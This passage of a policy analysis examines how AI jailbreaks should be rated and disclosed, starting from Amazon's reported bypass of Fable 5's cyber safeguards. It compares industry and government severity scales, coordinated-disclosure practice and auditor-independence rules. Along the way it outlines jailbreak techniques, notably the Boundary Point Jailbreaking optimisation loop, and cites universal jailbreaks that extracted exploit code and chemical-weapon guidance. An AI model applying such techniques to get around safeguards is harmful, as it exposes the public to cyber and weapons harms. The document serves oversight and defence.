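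This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawing it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It also makes the rating of one company's jailbreak depend on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on the CJS scale, even though attackers now have two ways to get the same help. A lab's own earlier models can also lower the rating. Anthropic's evidence that Amazon's finding was minor came partly from two models it already sold, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

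The discoverability criterion is harder to apply to Amazon's finding. Amazon kept the technique private, which suggests a score of zero if Amazon counts as a trusted reporter. But its researchers found the technique within two days of the model's release, and Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read their report, thought it was easy. Both points suggest a high score. Two careful assessors could therefore score the finding at opposite ends of the scale.

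### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers successful jailbreaks of a model's cyber safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four components as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These match Anthropic's criteria so closely that the framework probably grew out of the July draft.

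An assessor grades each component from 0 to 3. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak that gives attackers little therefore can't get a high rating merely because it is easy to find and use, and one that gives them a lot can't get a low rating merely because few people know about it. Anthropic's draft allowed an assessor to raise the rating in the second case but did not require it.

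The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release, according to Kumari. It plans to test this version on different jailbreaks and has invited public comments until 21 December 2026, so the framework could change considerably.

The Forum has no legal power over its members, but its guidance can influence both companies and governments. In Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on 4 June 2026, the Forum's executive director described it as an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which by September 2026 also listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five responses to US government consultations, including three to CAISI or its predecessor.

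All members of the Frontier Model Forum have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The members could therefore add a shared jailbreak rating to these frameworks. For example, a company could promise to restrict a model within a day of a jailbreak being rated critical. SpaceX was not a member in June, and its Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four models FAR.AI tested in July.

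More than a year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called the choice of baseline "an open question" and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. That report was about deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, but the same problem arises with jailbreaks.

### Rating Amazon's finding twice

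The two sets of ratings below are illustrations and do not come from the Forum, Anthropic or the government. Both apply the framework's four components to Amazon's finding. One set is based on Anthropic's replication on other models, and the other on the administration's view that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous without its safeguards.

| Component | Accepting Anthropic's replication | Accepting the administration's reading | Reason for the grade |
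|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | Disputed |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | The researchers found flaws in at least four pieces of software and got exploit code for one |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | The technique was easy, but an attacker would still have to build on the exploit code |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 | The researchers found it within two days but did not publish it |
| Simple total | 5 out of 12 | 8 out of 12 | |
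| Likely overall rating | Lowest | High | Capability gain sets the limits |

Adding up the grades alone would give fairly close results, 5 and 8, but the ceiling and floor widen the gap. The ceiling should put the finding at the bottom of the scale if there is no capability gain, despite its other grades, and the floor prevents its narrow scope from keeping the rating low if the gain is at the maximum. Another assessor might change the three middle grades, but the first rating would change little because the ceiling would still limit it.

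A jailbreak's severity rating depends on the baseline the assessor uses. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other public models and concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, because all eight models in its test reproduced the exploit code. Officials never published a rating, but they seem to have compared Fable 5 with and without working safeguards. Because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, they could assume that anyone who got past the safeguards gained abilities no other public model had.

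The baseline matters even if both sides look only at the exploit code. The code gives an attacker nothing beyond what the eight other models provide, but it gives more than a refusal, which is what Fable 5 was supposed to produce. With refusal as the baseline, the capability gain might be 1 or 2, and the finding would then be rated above the lowest level even though nobody had claimed that the code was special.

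It is unclear whether the Forum's wording rules out this second comparison. Kumari summarises capability gain as the "new or restricted capability" that a jailbreak unlocks. A capability that is new to attackers must go beyond their existing tools, but a restricted one could be anything the safeguards should have blocked, even if another model offers it freely. Unless the final version defines "restricted", the framework might not resolve the argument it is supposed to settle.

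An assessor needs both an agreed baseline and enough test results to apply it. Even with a clear baseline, the results in June would have been too limited, because Anthropic tested only the tasks in Amazon's report. If the technique also worked on harder code, capability gain could be rated 2 or 3 even by Anthropic's own standard.

### Giving the assessment to government

CNAS proposed in June 2026 that CAISI and the NSA should assess jailbreaks, as part of a standing government process. It suggested four criteria, which overlap with those of the two industry scales:

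| Question | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much does the technique work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easily can people use it? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | – |
| How easily can people obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
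| How long a conversation or task does it work for? | – | – | Depth |

Depth is the main addition. On this measure, the least serious jailbreak works for one question and answer, a deeper one keeps working through a long conversation, and the deepest works while the model carries out a long task on its own. Depth matters for cyberattacks because an attacker usually has to find a way in, gain more access and then reach the valuable data. A model that helps with every step is more useful to the attacker than one that answers a single question about a flaw. The industry scales may partly capture depth under breadth or ease of use, but neither scale grades it separately.

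The baseline problem also affects the CNAS criteria. The lowest grade for "unlocks" includes abilities that are already available, and the highest covers severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach, so the agencies would have to make the same comparison Anthropic did. CNAS also gave no numbers and no rule for combining the four criteria, so two officials could agree on every criterion and still disagree about overall severity.

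The proposal's main advantage is the testing. The agencies would reproduce the reported attack, try variations on it, and run it against models from several developers. This would show whether a result was narrow because the technique was limited or because the researchers stopped testing early. CAISI and the NSA sell no models, although both had reasons to defend the June order. They could also use classified information about attackers' tools that a company may not have, but outsiders could not then check the baseline.

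CNAS also wanted the agencies to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The balance can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak of its defences. In February, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method for attacking models without seeing their internal workings.

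The method lets attackers measure how close they came to succeeding, which a refusal doesn't show. The attacker starts with harmful requests that the model refuses, scrambles their text until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then adjusts the added attack text to raise the score while gradually removing the scrambling, until the model answers the original requests. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, though CNAS does not say that AISI used this method. An assessor who in January graded a technique as hard to discover might have had to change the grade by spring.

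### Companies that grade themselves

The firms behind the industry scales all develop models that may be rated. A severe rating could lead to lost sales, an expensive repair or another government order, so these firms share an interest in a lenient scale and in rules that put the burden of proof on whoever reports the jailbreak.

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and compete with it, so a severe rating for Claude would hurt them as investors but might help them as competitors. Amazon's position is the most awkward because it also reported the June finding, helped draft the July scale and belongs to the Forum. The drafts don't show who proposed which rule, so we can't conclude from these roles that Amazon shaped the scale to suit itself.

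The baseline rule shows how hard it can be to tell whom a rule favours. Anthropic proposed it, and it supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. But over time the rule should be hardest on whichever lab has the most capable model, including Anthropic whenever it leads. A jailbreak of a weaker model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so it gets a low rating even if the model's safeguards are terrible. Amazon's Nova models would probably benefit more from this than Claude would.

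The companies can reply that they have the expertise, since they know how their safeguards work, can test repairs, and see attempted jailbreaks that outsiders never hear about. The Frontier Model Forum says in *AI-Cyber Workstream* that its cyber work draws on people from universities and government as well as industry, and that experts review all its material before publication. Anthropic says that the government gave feedback on its July draft. This is a strong argument for letting the companies help write a severity scale, but a much weaker one for letting a company rate jailbreaks of its own models.

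Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise a jailbreak's severity level where "it is judged" that the calculation understates the risk, but it doesn't say who makes that judgment. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, several outside testers, including the head of FAR.AI, argue that labs dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide alone how quickly to fix them. The testers have an interest too, since a severe rating makes their discoveries look more important. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and the people who found it could easily disagree about its severity, just as Anthropic and the government did in June.

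Rivalry may keep the companies somewhat honest. If Google proposed a rule that excused its own weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the skill to notice and a reason to object. A company that wanted harsh ratings for Claude would also have to accept them for its own models. But rivals are poor checks on leniency that benefits all of them, and they have worked together through the Forum before when their interests matched. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. That cooperation may well have been good for security, but it also protected their profits.

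Finally, the companies can point out that anyone may comment on the drafts. Independent researchers could use the Forum's comment period to ask for a clearer baseline, a grade for depth or a named outside assessor. But the Forum decides which suggestions to accept. A government agency making a rule usually must publish the comments it receives and explain its choices, while the Forum, as a private body, has no general duty to do either. Anthropic asked people to send feedback to a company email address.

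Commenters could also criticise the framework more easily if they could try it on real cases. With ordinary software flaws, outside researchers can often use a public description to calculate their own CVSS score and challenge the software maker's. They cannot do this for the jailbreak that started the debate, because Amazon's report is still private. Anthropic and Amazon could each publish a rating of the jailbreak, with reasons for every grade, without revealing the prompts.

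## Which safeguards would limit the conflict, and what do current rules require?

With an agreed severity scale, a company with a conflict of interest could still choose which flaws to report, whom to tell first and what remedy to suggest. Other safeguards could limit that discretion, and companies and officials could adopt several of them without a new law. Illinois, California, the EU and the White House have set terms for independent auditors of AI developers, but none of those terms would have covered Amazon's warning about Fable 5.

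### Disclosure of stakes

The simplest safeguard is for a company to list its interests when it reports a flaw. Amazon could have given officials a page listing its shares in Anthropic, its computing contract, its investment in OpenAI, and the models and security tools it sells that compete with Anthropic's. No rule seems to require this of a company that phones a cabinet member. Officials knew that Amazon and Anthropic were partners, but they may have known much less about Amazon's terms with OpenAI.

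Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University estimate the value of coins in jars. Students acting as estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, while those acting as advisers could study it closely and then suggest a figure to an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about that second arrangement.

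| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average guess by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, and the estimator did not know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, and the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest raised their suggestions by another $4 when estimators knew about the conflict. Those estimators guessed about $6 below the suggestion, compared with about $3.35 for estimators who didn't know. The larger discount offset only two-thirds of the extra exaggeration, and the estimators who knew earned less than those who didn't. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel less guilty about exaggerating once the other person has been warned.

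The students played for small sums and had no reputation to protect, whereas Amazon will need officials to believe its next warning too. Officials can also test what a company tells them, which the estimators couldn't do. But officials have a harder task in one respect, because the estimators knew that their advisers wanted a high guess and therefore which way to correct. Amazon had reasons both to exaggerate the flaw and to play it down, and Scott Bessent could not have told from a list of its stakes which reasons were stronger. Disclosure is therefore most useful as a reason to check a claim, and it does little good if nobody checks.

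### Recusal and information barriers

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision in which one has an interest. US criminal law requires it of federal employees when a government decision would affect their own finances. The law does not apply to a chief executive who offers officials his opinion. Full recusal would also be a mistake for a company in Amazon's position, because officials would lose the company's finding as well as the opinion.

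A narrower version would work better, in which the provider hands over its evidence and answers factual questions but does not rate the danger or say what should happen to the model. Even then, the provider could influence the outcome by choosing which official to tell. Jassy took his warning to Bessent, who as Treasury Secretary would naturally think first about attacks on banks, whereas a technician at CAISI would probably have started by running the prompts.

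Information barriers limit the sharing of confidential information between groups inside a company. US securities law requires stockbrokers to keep written procedures to prevent staff from misusing such information. A cloud provider could similarly bar its red-teamers from discussing unpublished flaws with colleagues who manage the investment in the lab, negotiate its computing contract or build rival models. No federal rule seems to require this of cloud providers specifically, although a lab can ask for it in a contract. Anthropic's stock market listing adds a legal reason for such barriers. News of a flaw that could take a leading product offline might move the share price, so anyone at Amazon who traded on it before publication would risk a charge of insider trading.

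There is little evidence that such barriers work in cloud companies, and the FTC study gives some reason for doubt, since several companies seem to have treated the investment and the cloud contract as linked. A barrier also can't separate the roles of an executive who oversees both sides. Jassy is responsible for AWS, the Nova models and the investment in Anthropic, and he was the one who spoke to the government.

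A provider could adopt a standing rule that lets its head of security report flaws to officials without asking the chief executive. Officials would then hear from someone with less at stake in the outcome. The rule would also protect warnings that senior managers might prefer to withhold. Withheld warnings are probably the greater danger when a provider owns a large part of the lab.

### Where a finding should go first

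Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker and allows an agreed time for repair before telling others. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has coordinated this process for ordinary software since 1988. It accepts reports, passes them to every affected company and publishes an advisory after the repair. By default it waits up to 45 days for a repair before publishing, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

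According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), people who find jailbreaks have no dependable way to disclose them. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical and similar weapons, but finders must sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date. These agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn another lab whose model has the same weakness.

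Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure it faced in June, since its programme for weapons jailbreaks is still closed.

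Gleave and Barton-Cooper want every lab to accept jailbreak reports all year, publish its grading rules, and let people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms once a repair is in place or a deadline has passed. Non-disclosure agreements would have to allow reports to governments and other affected labs. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify affected labs and government agencies at the same time, and publish how long each lab took to repair its models. Participating labs would fund rewards for the finders. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the labs, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from better terms for testers. But their complaint about non-disclosure agreements is easy to check because they quote the labs' own rules. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI,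 a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets one of the few deadlines for publishing findings about AI. A developer that has signed the code may ask independent evaluators to delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer only in exceptional cases.

Coordinated disclosure needs an emergency exception, because waiting several weeks would be reckless if criminals were already using a jailbreak. A reasonable exception would let the finder tell the government and the lab at the same time if attackers are using the technique, or if it appears to give dangerous help that is not available elsewhere and the lab cannot block it within hours. The finder would have to write down which condition applied and why. Otherwise, a company could call any flaw an emergency when that suited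 it, and nobody could later show that it had been wrong.

### A record of who called whom

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, has a rule that could serve as a model for disclosing contacts between officials and companies about AI. In most of its open proceedings, a company may argue its case to officials by phone or in person, but it must file a summary for the public record, generally within two business days. A similar rule for frontier models would require officials and companies to record the date of each contact, who started it, who took part and what they discussed. Officials could publish the entry later and leave out technical details that might help attackers.

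Such a log would have shown whether officials asked Amazon for its view of Fable 5 or Jassy volunteered it, which five or more other companies called senior officials, and when anyone in government first contacted Anthropic. It would not have shown whether Amazon was right. People could evade the log by using private phones or describing calls vaguely, and no experiment shows how much such a log improves decisions. But keeping one takes very little work, and a false entry gives investigators something specific to disprove.

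### Government testing before government action

A government body can check a company's finding before officials act on it, and CAISI's agreements with AI labs should make this possible. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to the labs whose models it tests, and that it had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release, but the reported terms don't require officials to wait for its results.

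The standing process that CNAS proposed would fill part of this gap. CAISI and the NSA would receive every new report of a jailbreak, test the jailbreak, and grade its severity. They would then share the results across the government and decide what the public could safely learn. Officials would choose a response that matched the risk. At the mildest, they would have the lab block that one jailbreak. They could also ask the lab to rebuild its safeguards more broadly, restrict the model to users who have proved their identity or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the public. They could also protect likely targets, for example by helping banks secure their systems.

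In June the government went almost directly to the most severe of these options. Checking users' identities would have been particularly relevant, because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals.

The process would depend on the agencies' staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release under that framework, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little effect without enough people and tools. Checking one reported jailbreak takes much less work than evaluating a whole model, but CAISI would still need people on call at night and on weekends because a developer can release a model on any day.

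A second opinion from the UK's AI Security Institute would also help, because CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested to Axios that a capable agency should assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter. She thinks there will always be pressure to finish pre-release tests quickly. Testers who had studied the underlying model in the spring would have needed less time to judge Amazon's report in June.

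### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on evaluators' independence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on 473 plants and left about half of them under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more if their readings were accurate.

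Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants.

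The result is much stronger evidence than one from a laboratory game, because working auditors had real money at stake and dealt with real regulators. It applies best to routine audits, in which a lab hires a firm to report on its safeguards. Labs could pay into a common fund, and an agency could choose the evaluator and have another team repeat a random sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder with AI models than with factories, because few organisations have the skill to test a frontier model and many of those already work for the labs. The researchers made all their changes at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

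Technicians could settle a dispute over smoke readings by measuring again. Evaluators can likewise repeat a jailbreak, but no instrument measures how dangerous it is. Central assignment of evaluators should therefore do more to stop false claims that a safeguard works than to settle how serious a failure is. It would not have affected Amazon's warning, because nobody had hired Amazon to audit Fable 5.

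In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could have been very useful in June, because they could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 the same evening, with the safeguards on and off, and reported the results to officials.

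Evaluators' independence depends on who selects them, who can dismiss them and whether they may go to the government without the lab's permission. An evaluator who relies on the lab for pay and daily access is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. A central fund could pay evaluators, but access is harder to secure because a lab that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it. A host's employees would be poor evaluators, since they would see unreleased models that compete with their own company's.

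### What current rules require of an auditor

Labs still do much of their safety testing themselves, Kumari reported in November 2026 (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the safety framework required by the state's SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

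Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make payment depend on the result. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, so none of them could audit it. SpaceX owns no shares in Anthropic but rents it a data centre, so whether it could be the auditor depends on whether "financial interest" includes a large contract.

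The law gives the public only limited access to auditors' findings. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. If both are right, a developer might satisfy the law by sending officials the same redacted copy it publishes.

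California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a lab to hire one. Under the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors it has approved for their expertise in AI risk. The agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, is free of the assessed company's control, and has "no operational or management dependence" on that company. The lab may pay the auditor a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings.

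These terms mainly protect an auditor from pressure by the lab and do much less to address an auditor that owns part of the lab. Amazon could argue that it manages its financial conflict and that Anthropic does not control Amazon. But the agency could reject Amazon because of its shares, or because it runs its shopping assistant and other products on Claude, which looks like operational dependence. SB 813 also requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so Amazon's engineers could help write the criteria even if Amazon never met them.

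The second law, AB 1405, is stricter. From 2029, anyone who conducts an audit required by state law must register with California. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from taking a job if they have a financial, business or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence, and from evaluating a system they operated for the company under audit. The second restriction matters particularly for cloud providers. Claude runs on Amazon's machines, so an Amazon auditor who checked how Anthropic protects its model might be checking Amazon's own work.

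Under AB 1405, a lab can still choose and pay its auditor, and reasonable pay does not in itself count as a conflict of interest. Lawmakers also shortened the ban on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version of the bill extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final law applies it only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join Anthropic the following year may therefore be reluctant to criticise it.

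The EU's voluntary code dates from July 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test models that could pose a systemic risk. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Amazon probably wouldn't count as independent of Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's profit in one quarter of 2026. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

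The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the vaguest. Its signatories promise four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the third promise, to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

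The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI does not define independence or explain how to handle a conflict of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but found that it left questions open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft attended the event but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

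| Rule | Must a lab use an outside auditor? | Who chooses the auditor? | Could Amazon audit Anthropic? | Does it cover informal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The lab | No, because it owns shares | No |
| California SB 813 | No | The lab, if it wants a state-approved auditor | Doubtful; the state agency would decide | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The lab | Almost certainly not | No |
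| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The lab | Probably not | No, only evaluators who meet its terms |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally binding | The lab | Nothing in it forbids this | No |

Four of the five would probably keep Amazon from auditing Anthropic. But all of them let the lab choose its auditor, the part of the old system that Duflo and colleagues replaced in Gujarat. None of them covers a company that tests a model on its own initiative and then phones the government. AB 1405, the clearest example, defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a model "on behalf of a third party" and covers only audits needed to comply with state law. As far as anyone knows, Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own behalf.

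### Amazon's finding under a combined procedure

The timetable below applies several of these safeguards to Amazon's finding. It is an illustration, not an official proposal. It starts when Amazon's researchers confirm that they have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First hour | Amazon's head of security sends Anthropic the prompts, the model's answers and a statement of Amazon's stakes. She decides whether the emergency exception applies and writes down why. |
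| Hour 2 | If it applies, she sends CAISI the same file. CAISI logs the contact and confirms that Anthropic has the evidence. |
| Hours 2 to 6 | CAISI repeats the attack on Fable 5 and gives the same tasks to several other public models. |
| Hours 6 to 18 | CAISI and the NSA try the technique on harder code. Anthropic blocks the known prompts and starts on a broader repair. |
| Hours 18 to 22 | The agencies grade the severity. Anthropic replies in writing, and Amazon answers factual questions only. |
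| Hours 22 to 24 | Officials choose the mildest measure that deals with the risk and set a date on which it ends. |
| Day 3 | CAISI tests the repair, and officials lift, extend or tighten the measure. |
| After the repair | The government publishes the log, the grade and its reasons. |

It is debatable whether Amazon's finding was an emergency. Nobody has reported attackers using the technique, and the vulnerabilities were either public or planted by the researchers. But Amazon had tested only Anthropic's models, so its head of security could not have known whether other models would give the same help. Fable 5 was also available to hundreds of millions of people. A careful person would probably have told CAISI that day, so the government would have learned of the flaw about as early as it did.

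By hour 6, CAISI would have had the comparison that Anthropic published only after the dispute. If Anthropic's results were right, the agencies would have known that Amazon's examples gave attackers very little help. They would then have spent the night checking whether the technique also worked on harder code. If the technique failed there, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online while it trained a new classifier. If it worked, officials would have had good reason to withdraw Fable 5, and they could have left Mythos 5 running for the organisations they had already approved.

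The timetable depends on testers working this fast, which seems realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 from scratch within hours, and CAISI would start with working prompts. The harder tests might well take longer than 12 hours. Officials would then have to decide on partial results, but they would know which results were missing.

### The costs of a slower and more formal process

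The obvious drawback is delay. In June the government took roughly a day to act without any formal procedure, so a 24-hour process would have added little delay. In a worse case, such as criminals already using a jailbreak against hospitals, even six hours could be too long, and officials would need the power to pause a model first and test it afterwards.

Whether to pause first depends heavily on how quickly officials would reverse a mistake. In this invented example, one unit of cost is the harm done by taking the model offline for a day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is serious. A serious flaw gives attackers a 1% chance each day of a successful attack, which would do as much harm as 1,000 days offline. Leaving the model online for a day of testing then has an expected cost of one unit:

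10% × 1% × 1,000 = 1

Pausing the model during that day is a waste only if the flaw turns out to be minor:

90% × 1 day = 0.9

The two options have about the same expected loss. But if an unnecessary pause lasts 18 days, as the restrictions on Fable 5 did, the expected loss from pausing first rises to 16.2 units, much more than from testing first. Officials therefore have a stronger case for acting quickly if every emergency order expires within a few days unless new evidence supports it.

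Formal procedures could also discourage warnings. A cloud provider that has to name itself in a log may worry about angering a lab that spends billions of dollars with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that legal scholars have warned since 2024 that labs may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone sue them. A provider that sells the model could also fear lawsuits, and either concern could lead it to stop looking for flaws.

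In the invented example from the discussion of Amazon's motives, an investor reported 12 serious flaws and 8 minor ones. Officials would lose all 12 serious warnings if they refused reports from companies with a stake, but only about three if extra paperwork made the investor drop a quarter of its reports at random. Some paperwork may help, because a company is more likely to skip reporting a trivial flaw than a dangerous one.

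Officials can limit this burden by asking a company that reports a flaw only for its evidence, a short statement of its stakes and its reason for going to the government, which should take an hour or two. Officials would do the rest, including testing, keeping the log and explaining their decision. Contracts between labs and cloud providers could also protect honest reports by barring a lab from ending a deal or suing because its host told CAISI about a real flaw.
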